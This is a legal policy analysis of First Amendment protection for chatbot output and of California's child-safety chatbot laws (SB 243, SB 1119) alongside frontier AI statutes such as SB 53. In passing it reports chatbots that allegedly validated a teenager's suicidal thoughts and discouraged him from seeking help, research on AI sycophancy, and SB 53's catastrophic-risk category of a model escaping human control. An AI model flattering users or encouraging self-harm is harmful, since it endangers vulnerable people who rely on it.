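A chatbot has no constitutional rights under current law, so any protection for its output has to come from the rights of a person or company. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) considers three such rights: the creator's right to speak, the user's right to speak and the user's right to listen.

The argument that a chatbot's output is its developer's speech starts from the settled rule that companies have speech rights. A developer selects the training data, sets the goals of further training and decides what the model should refuse to do. Barthold compares these decisions to those of a newspaper editor or a parade organizer, which the Supreme Court protected in *Tornillo* and *Hurley*. If the developer's decisions are expressive, a law that overrides their results restricts the developer's expression.

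Salib objects that an AI developer, unlike an editor, does not know what the product will say. A system like ChatGPT is designed to be able to say almost anything, including things its makers have never considered or would reject. Salib compares developers to parents, who influence how a child talks but do not speak the child's words. A video game is different because its designer can build a particular story into it.

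Two Stanford law graduates, Austin and Levy, turn this objection into a test they call "speech certainty". As Columbia Journalism Review describes it, words count as speech only if the speaker "knows what he said when he said it". Austin and Levy conclude that the First Amendment does not protect the output of any machine-learning system trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. The test is clear, but it would also exclude the output of many search engines and feeds, which use models trained this way. Adopting it would therefore settle the question about feeds that the Supreme Court left open in *Moody*.

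The objection is stronger for individual sentences than for general policies. A developer cannot predict a chatbot's exact reply to a teenager. But a developer that trains its model to refuse to write racist propaganda expects and wants those refusals. A law requiring the model to write the propaganda would override a choice much like Facebook's decision to remove hate speech. Child-safety laws usually target outputs that no developer wants to defend, such as encouragement to commit suicide. A company that calls such a reply a malfunction will have trouble arguing that the reply is also the company's message.

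Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in her *Moody* concurrence. She contrasted an algorithm that carries out its designers' decision to remove posts supporting a particular position with a platform whose owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool and ask it to remove hateful posts. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a large language model decides what is hateful. Barrett did not answer, and no other Justice joined the opinion. Her example also involved an AI tool removing people's posts rather than writing text. Barthold thinks that requiring a human choice behind each output is both legally wrong and unworkable. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson more cautiously call the question hard where the people involved could not have predicted the output, but think courts may not need to answer it because users have rights too.

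*AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026), from the conservative America First Policy Institute, takes Barrett's doubt further. It argues that chatbots mostly respond to prompts and so may have weaker protection, as tools rather than speakers. Thayer cites the *Moody* footnote about feeds that respond solely to users' behavior, but the comparison is weak. A feed that shows someone more cat videos follows a preference the user has already revealed, while a chatbot composes an answer that the user did not have. A librarian's answers also respond to queries, and they are still speech.

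Thayer's advice does not depend on this argument. He recommends that Congress require chatbot users to open accounts, verify their ages and, if they are children, link their accounts to a parent's. He expects a court to treat an age-check rule as content-neutral if it applies to all chatbots. If so, the broadest law would be the easiest to defend, and legislators worried about companion apps would have a constitutional reason to cover general assistants and their adult users too. That would support the predictions about adults and general-purpose products, though an account requirement would not change the model itself.

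### The user as speaker

Another possibility is that the output is the user's speech. In a 2023 paper that Salib quotes, the law professor Cass Sunstein imagines a person who uses AI to produce material that the government then forbids. Sunstein argues that the government is regulating a person, and that it is "not relevant that AI generated the text". On this view a chatbot is like a typewriter, and a ban on campaign leaflets written with AI would restrict the people who hand them out.

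Salib replies that people usually prompt a chatbot because they want something they have not already thought of, so its answer is no more their speech than another person's answer would be. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts that human speech keeps its protection when someone amplifies it through a model, but does not treat everything a model produces as speech.

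Sunstein's argument therefore works best when someone adopts the output and publishes it. It is much weaker for a companion chatbot, whose appeal is that somebody else seems to be replying. Role-playing falls in between. A teenager who writes a fantasy story with a chatbot contributes part of the text, and a rule that stopped the chatbot from replying would end the story.

FIRE agrees that the machine has no rights and bases protection on the developer's design and the user's choice of words. Its argument shows that a prompt is speech, which matters for age checks and time limits, but not that the reply is speech too. Thayer says that a chatbot is no more a "modern public square" than a child's diary. The comparison is a reason not to treat chatbots like social networks, but a state that controlled what a child could write in a diary would plainly be restricting speech.

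### The listener's right to receive information

Most people who argue that a chatbot's output is protected rely on the reader's First Amendment rights. Their best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office withhold Corliss Lamont's copy of *Peking Review*, a magazine from Communist China, unless he returned a postcard confirming that he wanted it. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it limited Lamont's own rights as the addressee, so it did not matter whether the foreign publisher had any.

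For chatbots, the argument is that people have a right to receive information and ideas, even from a speaker that has no rights, and that a chatbot's answers contain both. A law that blocks the answers therefore restricts the people who asked for them. Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) against a reply that a state might make, that users are entitled only to what a developer can lawfully offer. In *Smith*, Los Angeles had punished a bookseller for possessing an obscene book. The Court struck down the ordinance because a seller liable for every book in the shop would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones.

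The argument is weakest in assuming that a chatbot's answers are speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* objects that a falling tree does not become a speaker because somebody hears it. People also get information from thermometers, which are not speakers either. *Lamont* does not resolve this objection, because human beings wrote *Peking Review*. But a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, can produce arguments and stories, and a reader can think about them in the same way whoever or whatever wrote them.

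In his 2021 paper *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig agrees with much of this reading of precedent but dislikes the result. Salib reports that Lessig found plenty of authority for protecting speech regardless of its source, but warned that an "unthinking application" of ordinary doctrine could have profound consequences for democracy. Lessig concluded that courts should rethink the doctrine. He wrote before ChatGPT, so he did not consider how current models work.

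Salib's position is less absolute than the title of his article suggests. He accepts that people have a First Amendment interest in receiving AI output, and that AI can help them produce their own speech, for example by editing a draft. But he thinks a law that restricts listening, or the tools people use to speak, burdens protected speech only indirectly, and that courts should therefore apply intermediate scrutiny or something milder. This would give legislators considerable but not unlimited freedom.

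Precedent is divided on how strong the listener's right is. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court recognized that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person, but still let the government keep him out of the country. Barthold, who surveys many decisions that favor listeners, concedes that this one is "a wash". It is also an immigration case, and courts defer heavily to the government on immigration. In *Lamont*, by contrast, the Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda mailed from abroad. The listener argument will probably win chatbots some protection, but a court could accept it and still review a chatbot law less strictly than the Supreme Court reviewed California's video-game law.

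Minors also have a right to receive speech, within limits. *Brown* concerned their access to other people's games. In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), students sued a school board that had removed books from school libraries. The lead opinion recognized a right of students to "receive and consider" ideas, but no majority joined that part, and the Court decided only that the case could go to trial over the board's motives. *Ginsberg* lets states restrict minors' access to material that is obscene for minors, so a ban on chatbots engaging in sexual role-play with children could survive even if chatbot output is speech.

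Thayer would restrict minors' rights much further, and quotes Justice Thomas's view, from his dissent in *Brown*, that the founding generation recognized no right to speak to children without going through their parents. The majority rejected that view, so a lower court could not adopt it as the rule.

### What the judge decided in Garcia

Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, relied on listeners' rights in the first case to test any of these theories against a chatbot. Megan Garcia had sued the company and Google after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had become attached to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and that Garcia's proposed changes to the app would violate users' right to receive them.

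On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the suit proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU. She also ruled that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, including a right to receive the chatbot's "speech".

Conway found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, or why chatbots resemble the video games that courts have protected. The law firm Mintz (2025) notes that she also drew on Barrett's concurrence. In a footnote, she wrote that a chatbot is not a "person" and that the Bill of Rights does not protect it. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this a strawman because nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot and the defendants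 were companies with full First Amendment rights.

A court deciding a motion to dismiss considers whether the suit could succeed if its allegations are true. Conway denied most of the motion, which let the case continue and left the company free to raise the First Amendment again once there was evidence. She did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and her ruling would not have bound another court if she had. The Tech Justice Law Project, which brought the suit, nonetheless summarized the decision as meaning that "the outputs are not protected speech", and legislators who repeat that summary are misstating the ruling.

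Conway's two conclusions are also hard to reconcile, because users can have a right to receive the chatbot's speech only if its output is speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticizes the decision. Barrett's concurrence was an odd authority for it, since she was asking about a platform's own editorial choices and the company had based its defense on its users' rights.

Goldman suggests a tactical reason for that defense. By talking about listeners, a developer can avoid admitting that it published the words, which might hurt it in a defamation case. But in doing so, the company gave up some of its best arguments. Goldman thinks that stringing words together is speech by definition, and that the only real question is whose speech it is. Meetali Jain, the founder of the Tech Justice Law Project, told Columbia Journalism Review that words and speech are different things and that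 only speech deserves protection. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had similarly argued to Conway that a model generates text by statistical methods and without human intent.

FIRE urged immediate review by a higher court, warning that early decisions about a new technology can become the default for decades. Instead, the case settled "without a definitive answer" (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*).

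The ruling on users' rights may be more useful to developers than the better-known remark about speech. It conflicts in spirit with *Yost*, in which the Sixth Circuit would not let NetChoice assert minors' rights because its members profited from minors' attention. A companion-chatbot developer would face the same objection, and it might be stronger if the state alleged that children had become dependent on the product. Even Goldman, who thinks Conway was wrong about speech, was "extremely uncomfortable" invoking a listener's rights when the listener was allegedly addicted and had used what he received to harm himself.

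### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In 2026, another federal judge avoided the speech question in a case about images. Minnesota's H.F. 1606 lets the state fine companies whose technology enables people to create AI-generated nude images of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The legislature passed the ban by a combined vote of 197 to 1, and it became law on May 7.

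xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect. It argues that the definition of nudity is so broad that the law covers shirtless men, ordinary swimwear and satire. Gizmodo describes one of its examples, an image of Governor J.D. Pritzker of Illinois and former Governor Chris Christie of New Jersey as sumo wrestlers.

Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI an emergency order against Minnesota's AI nudification law on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, MLex reports in *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He ruled that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. The company had waited almost three months after the law passed, and Frank thought it "would have acted more quickly" if it had genuinely feared such harm. His assessment of harm also considered the changes xAI had already made to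 Grok in Minnesota, according to Ticong's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (2026). He found that the balance of harms and the public interest favored the state "steeply", and noted that xAI did not dispute Minnesota's interest in curbing the images.

The Supreme Court said in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury, so a judge who thinks a speech claim will probably succeed normally finds irreparable harm as well. Unusually for a speech case, xAI's delay allowed Frank to reject its motion without saying whether AI-generated images are speech. A company that sues more promptly may get a different result.

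The ban is some evidence that a law aimed at an AI harm to children can reach a general-purpose product. It affected Grok before any court had ruled on its constitutionality, and Attorney General Keith Ellison defends it partly as a measure against child sexual abuse material, though it also protects adults. The ban is much weaker evidence that such laws will change the models themselves, because xAI changed what Grok does in one state, which a company can probably do by filtering requests by the user's location.

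### Chiles and rules about what a chatbot may say

If courts treat chatbot output as speech, a state may argue that its law regulates something else, such as therapy or product design. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* on March 31, 2026, makes that argument harder. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. Colorado barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and support. Violators could be fined or lose their licenses. The lower courts treated the ban as a regulation of professional conduct that needed only a rational basis.

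The Supreme Court reversed, eight to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the state could not turn Chiles's speech into conduct by calling it a treatment. The law discriminated by viewpoint because it let her express one view of her clients' sexuality and forbade the opposite view. The Court treats viewpoint discrimination as the worst kind of content-based restriction. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test.

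Gorsuch left states room to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, to restrict speech closely tied to unlawful conduct, and to regulate conduct for reasons unrelated to any message, as when a ban on outdoor fires happens to prevent flag burning. He also distinguished malpractice suits, because a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, and that requirement protects a good deal of speech. On this reasoning, a family's suit over a death may be easier to defend than a statute that fines a developer for what its chatbot says, whether or not anyone was hurt.

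NetChoice's *SCOTUS to Colorado* asserts that the ruling's implications "extend directly to AI". This assumes that words without a human speaker are speech, a question the Court had no reason to consider because Chiles is a person. A state could therefore accept the whole opinion and still deny that a chatbot's output is speech. But if a court decides that it is, *Chiles* will make it difficult to defend a ban on flattery as a rule about design.

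Rules about suicide are a harder case. A law that forbids a chatbot to encourage suicide but lets it discourage suicide favors one side, and a developer could call that viewpoint discrimination. The state would answer that it is trying to prevent deaths, not to suppress an opinion. That answer would be more persuasive if the law covered only instructions, or urging a particular user to act, and exempted philosophical discussion and a novel's sympathetic treatment of suicide. The exception for speech tied to unlawful conduct might help the state, since assisting a suicide is a crime in many states, but suicide itself is generally legal.

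Courts might apply a less demanding test to a rule that doesn't favor a viewpoint. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the result in *Chiles* but wrote that courts may not need to apply strict scrutiny to content-based health-care rules if they are viewpoint-neutral and pose little risk of censorship. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, would have given states still more freedom to regulate treatment. These three Justices are two short of a majority, and they were discussing human professionals rather than chatbots.

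Kagan's distinction matters for state laws on therapy chatbots. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, and Mario Treto Jr., who runs the state's professional licensing department, told Fortune (2025) that therapy is "more than just word exchanges" and requires empathy and clinical judgment. After *Chiles*, a state cannot rely on the first point alone, because the Court treated a therapist's words as speech even though they were also therapy. The second point, about qualifications, is stronger, because Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally determined who is qualified to practice, not which views a qualified person may express. Nevada's law, as DLA Piper (2025) describes it, bars companies from offering AI systems programmed to provide services that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided them. It applies whatever the system advises, so it avoids the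 viewpoint discrimination the Court found in Colorado's law. Barthold still regards sweeping bans on expert advice from AI as content-based restrictions that fail strict scrutiny.

In *Chiles*, the majority gave little weight to the fact that Colorado's law protected only minors. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation criticizes the Court for neglecting this point. The decision offers no support to states that hope a court will relax the test because a chatbot law covers only children.

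Companies are already citing *Chiles* against AI laws unrelated to children. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes a suit that xAI filed in April over Colorado's SB 24-205, a law against algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued that the law would make it alter its model to promote the state's views on fairness, and that the law was viewpoint-based because it exempted AI systems used to increase diversity. Colorado repealed the provisions at issue in May, leaving the suit's future uncertain. RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, has cited *Chiles* against a New York law on pricing algorithms. New York replies that counseling, unlike a price-fixing conspiracy, is generally lawful. The court had not ruled by mid-July.

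Developers will raise the same free-speech defense against general AI laws as against child-safety laws, and it will sometimes be stronger. A developer challenging a law that covers adults can invoke adults' right to receive information. Against that argument, the state cannot rely on *Ginsberg* or parental authority, or object, as in *Yost*, that the developer is exploiting the people it claims to represent.

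## Chatbot laws for children and the models they reach

California passed two laws on how chatbots may interact with children while judges were avoiding the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. The more ambitious one, SB 1119, requires companies to assess a chatbot's risks before release and to hire independent auditors. It is the best available test of the claim that child-safety law is a route to general AI regulation, because it affects adult users, covers general-purpose products and uses regulatory tools that also appear in frontier AI laws.

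### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025. Under the enacted text (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025), an operator must maintain a protocol to prevent its companion chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. That duty covers users of every age. Starting in July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

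SB 243 does not require a risk assessment or an audit. According to the trade group TechNet, early versions required a third-party audit, but legislators removed the requirement after companies explained the cost and the risk to proprietary information (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026).

Many parents and advocates had wanted Newsom to sign a different bill, AB 1064, as Wolffe reported in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*. That bill had already lost its own audit requirement. In its final form, it would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might amount to a ban on minors' use. His concern has some force, because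 developers can make harmful replies rare but can hardly show that a system able to produce almost any sentence is incapable of producing a harmful one. Newsom promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026, building on SB 243.

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure with rules on age assurance, risk assessments, content, privacy, audits and enforcement. A coalition of child-safety and technology policy groups objected to the measure's terms and to OpenAI's part in writing rules for itself. Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure contained "numerous loopholes". Flaws in a ballot measure are also hard to correct, because California's legislature generally cannot amend a law that voters have adopted unless the law allows it or the voters agree. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the campaign, and legislators used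 the measure's framework as the starting point for SB 1119 and a parallel bill, AB 2023.

OpenAI, a leading developer, had backed risk assessments and audits for children's chatbots before the legislature passed either. It had also praised the signing of SB 243, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. This support is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept the same duties for its models in general, because the company was facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death and had helped write the measure's terms. The Assembly committee's July list of supporters and opponents of SB 1119 does not include OpenAI.

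Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, introduced SB 1119 in February 2026. The bill is formally named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. The bill had a Republican coauthor. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records that the Senate first passed it 39–0 in May. The Assembly passed it 64–4 at the end of August, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on September 10.

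### What the opponents won

The Assembly amended the bill on August 17 and 28, during the bill's last two weeks there. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), differs considerably from the June version that the committee analyzed.

| Provision | June 25 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Independent audit | Every year, under rules set by the attorney general | Every two years, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
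| Full audit report | Goes to the attorney general, who may share it with researchers | Goes to the attorney general only on request, for cause |
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" replies, with a definition | No "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" |
| Notifications to children | Off during specified hours, unless a parent changes it | Off at all hours, unless a parent changes it |
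| Romance | No specific ban | No expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child |
| Punitive damages | Available to prosecutors and families | Not mentioned |

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The coalition argued that yearly assessments were impractical, that audits under European law had become continuous and expensive, and that the liability provisions were too punitive. The legislature accepted much of this criticism. After the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, complained about the cost of audits, the legislature also delayed the audit requirement until 2032 for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, though they must still assess risks.

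The opponents lost on other points. The law still contains the phrase "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child," which the coalition had called nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in development and resilience. The coalition had also called the definition of "sycophantic" subjective. Legislators deleted the definition in response, which leaves each company to decide how much praise is appropriate in a given context.

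Some supporters thought the June version was too weak. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a ban on programming chatbots to simulate affection or friendship with children. The final law does not include that ban, but it requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or from claiming a special understanding of the child.

TechNet complained that operators would have to follow two overlapping sets of rules for minors. The legislature responded by deleting SB 243's special duties to users known to be minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no delayed effective date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, as most California laws do, but the protections that replace those duties start on July 1. This may leave a six-month gap in which neither statute would require operators to keep chatbots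 from showing minors sexually explicit images or to remind minors to take breaks. SB 243's crisis protocol would remain in force.

### What a company has to do

SB 1119's main duties apply to companies that let children use a companion chatbot. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must evaluate whether using it could cause a child physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, a highly offensive invasion of privacy or illegal discrimination. It must summarize the results, cite the public benchmarks it consulted and describe any other tests it used. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found. The law sets no passing score, and the company does not need anyone's approval to release the chatbot.

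By default, the chatbot cannot carry memories from one conversation to the next, send notifications, run a session longer than an hour or talk to a child for more than two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the chatbot may save conversations for the user to resume, as long as the company does not use them to build a lasting profile.

The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behavior. Some, such as encouraging self-harm or producing sexual abuse material, have few defenders. Others, such as claiming to feel emotion or trying to treat a health problem, occur in ordinary conversation. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, whose standard depended on what a chatbot was capable of doing. SB 1119 addresses his objection by making compliance depend on whether the company made a reasonable effort to prevent the behavior, so a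 single bad reply would not prove a violation.

If a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

### Adults who use the same chatbots

Every operator of a companion chatbot must either determine its users' ages or treat all of them as children. To determine ages, it uses the signal that phones and computers will send under AB 1043. If it cannot get an age that way, it must reasonably determine whether a user is an adult, as SB 976 requires for personalized feeds.

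An operator that does not establish its users' ages must give adults the children's product, a chatbot that would not remember earlier conversations, would stop after two hours a day and could not flirt. The operator could lift the time and memory limits only for someone it actually knew was not a child, so an adult who wanted the full product would still have to establish their age. An operator with many adult customers has little reason to skip age checks.

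Most adults will probably notice little, because they will have entered a birth date when setting up their phones. The burden will be greater where no age signal is available, as may happen in a web browser. SB 1119 therefore confirms the prediction that rules for children affect adults, but the effect is mild. Companies classify everyone by age, and adults who are classified correctly keep the product they had.

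A company can also avoid most of SB 1119's requirements by barring children, as Character.AI announced it would do after several lawsuits. Such a company does not have to conduct risk assessments, undergo audits or limit what its chatbot tells adults, but it must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. SB 1119 leaves each company to decide whether to impose the kind of ban that Newsom feared AB 1064 could cause, but it gives companies that earn little from minors a good reason to impose one.

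Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, asked legislators to apply the bill to all users. The committee's own evidence supports that request. A study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people's answers did, and it did not treat the danger as limited to vulnerable users. The committee also described the suicide of a 23-year-old in Texas after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. In December 2025, forty-two state attorneys general had written to thirteen AI companies about the same tendencies. They asked for safety tests before release, recall procedures and independent audits, and did not limit those requests to products for children.

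Oakland Privacy also asked for audits every two years instead of every year. The legislature made that change but kept the main protections for children. Legislators were nearly unanimous about protecting children, but they did not turn the children's law into a general one, even though an organized group had asked them to and evidence was available.

### General assistants and their models

SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what a system can do rather than how a company markets it. The definition exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that talk only about the game, and some voice-activated speakers.

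According to the Assembly committee's analysis, general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, because many speak in the first person, use emotional language and remember earlier conversations. TechNet reads the definition the same way, and objects that the time limits would apply to an assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. A court could read the definition more narrowly, but because the law's supporters and opponents agree that it covers general assistants, companies that make them would be taking a considerable risk by ignoring the law.

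SB 1119 regulates whoever makes a chatbot available to users in California, which is still different from regulating the model behind it. If a startup builds a companion app on a model it rents from OpenAI, the startup has to assess the app. OpenAI has to assess ChatGPT, but not a model it sells to a bank for analyzing documents. The law also excludes chatbots that an organization provides only to its own staff for work.

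The assessment can still affect when a model reaches the public. A "substantial modification" includes any new version that materially changes how a chatbot performs, and replacing the underlying model would usually do that. The company must finish its assessment before making the new version available to "users in the state", which includes adults. A company that admits children might therefore have to finish child-safety tests before adults in California could use its latest model in the same chatbot. It could try to avoid this by treating the adult version as a separate product. Even if that failed, the delay would probably be short, because developers already test new models before release and could run these evaluations at the same time.

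A company could also make most of the required changes by adding a mode for teenagers, without altering the model. The ban on flattery is the most likely exception, because flattery comes partly from how developers train a model, and it would be hard to build a filter that distinguishes deserved praise from excessive praise. A company might find it easier to train a less flattering model and give it to everyone. But the law requires only reasonable measures, and instructing the model to be more candid with children might be enough.

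### The same tools in frontier AI law

Several frontier AI laws also require companies to assess risks and publish information about them. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's two audit laws of September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, apply to the auditors. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) calls them the first such standards in the nation.

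| Law | What triggers the duties | Risk covered | Auditor | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1119 (California) | Releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that children may use | Physical, financial, severe psychological, privacy and discrimination harms to a child | Independent auditor by 2029, then every two years | Child safety policy and a summary of each audit | Up to $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; families can sue over some violations |
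| SB 53 (California) | Training a frontier model, with a report at each release | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | None required | Safety framework and a report on each model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Being a large frontier developer, from January 2027 | Severe risks from frontier models | None required | Safety framework | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
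| AB 1405 (California) | Auditing an AI system for compliance with state law, from 2029 | Whatever the other law covers | Must register with the state and be independent | Registry of auditors | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
| SB 813 (California) | Applying for state recognition as an expert auditor | AI risks generally | Voluntary | Criteria for recognition | Loss of recognition |

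Illinois has gone further than New York or California in regulating frontier AI developers. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 53 and SB 1119 hardly overlap in the risks they cover. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits catastrophic risk to three situations: a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. That definition excludes the death of one teenager after months of conversation. SB 1119 lets a company reuse an assessment prepared for another law only if its scope is substantially similar, so an evaluation of whether a model can help build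 a biological weapon would not qualify.

The two laws also use the term "incident reporting" for different things. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. SB 1119 gives the public ways to report problems to the company and, from 2028, to the attorney general. A company that knows a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of its chatbot must preserve the conversations for at least three years and notify a parent if practicable, but it does not have to tell the state. SB 53 is therefore a better model for mandatory incident reports.

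SB 1119 has stronger enforcement than SB 53. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation (Recording Law, *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*, 2026), a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Penalties under SB 1119 depend on the number of children affected, so a negligent violation involving 200 children could cost $1 million, and a popular chatbot may have far more young users than that. Families can also sue under SB 1119 if a child suffers actual harm because a company lacked, for example, a crisis protocol or reasonable measures against the listed behavior, but not merely because the company skipped its risk assessment or audit.

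### Which came first

Frontier AI laws did not depend on child-safety laws passing first. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits of frontier developers. Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier AI law, two weeks before he signed the chatbot law SB 243 and almost a year before he signed SB 1119. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois adopted its audit requirement for frontier developers two months before California required audits for children's chatbots.

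The arguments for these laws were also different. SB 53's legislative findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not children. According to the findings, the bill's principles came from a working group on frontier models. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney likewise traced SB 813, which he wrote, to the recommendations of the governor's panel on AI.

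Some of the borrowing may have gone the other way. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. SB 1119 originally required a yearly assessment but ended up with a similar trigger. It also uses SB 53's threshold of $500 million to decide which companies need audits before 2032. These similarities suggest borrowing but don't prove it, since AB 2013, California's earlier law on training data, also refers to substantial modifications, and legislators may have copied a familiar phrase.

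The two efforts share people as well. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064 and AB 1405 and was one of SB 1119's three authors. The advocacy group Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, supported SB 1119 and urged legislators to strengthen it. The overlap makes it easier for ideas to move between child-safety and frontier AI bills.

An early draft of SB 813 is the clearest attempt to connect child-safety law with general AI regulation. The draft would have created a commission on AI standards and safety. But if California enacted AB 1709, its bill on social media features for minors, and that law included an e-safety commission, the e-safety commission would have done the job instead, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A commission created to protect children online would then have overseen safety standards for AI in general, which is almost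 exactly what people who fear child-safety law as a wedge predict.

On August 24, 2026, legislators removed the commission from SB 813, along with provisions directing the state to develop minimum standards. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed the changes. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), specifies that no developer has to undergo an audit to offer an AI system in California. McNerney's office calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

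A week later, the same legislature passed SB 1119 with mandatory audits. This contrast is the best evidence that child safety makes such duties easier to enact. California legislators were willing to require audits of chatbots for children but not of AI in general, though the same was not true in Illinois.

SB 1119 may also help general regulation, though less visibly, through its audit section. The section has two versions, and because Newsom signed AB 1405, the one that applies leaves most of the rules on auditors' qualifications and independence to that law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), those rules forbid auditors from evaluating their own work or negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. They apply to audits under any California law that requires an AI system to have certain internal controls.

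Child-safety audits could therefore give AI auditors their first steady business, and those auditors could then audit AI systems for other purposes. A later bill on cybersecurity, for example, could require an audit without having to create a registry or define auditor independence. But existing chatbots need their first child-safety audit by January 1, 2029, which is also the state's deadline for opening the registry. Unless the state opens it early, unregistered auditors will do these first audits, and they may not yet have to follow AB 1405's detailed rules.

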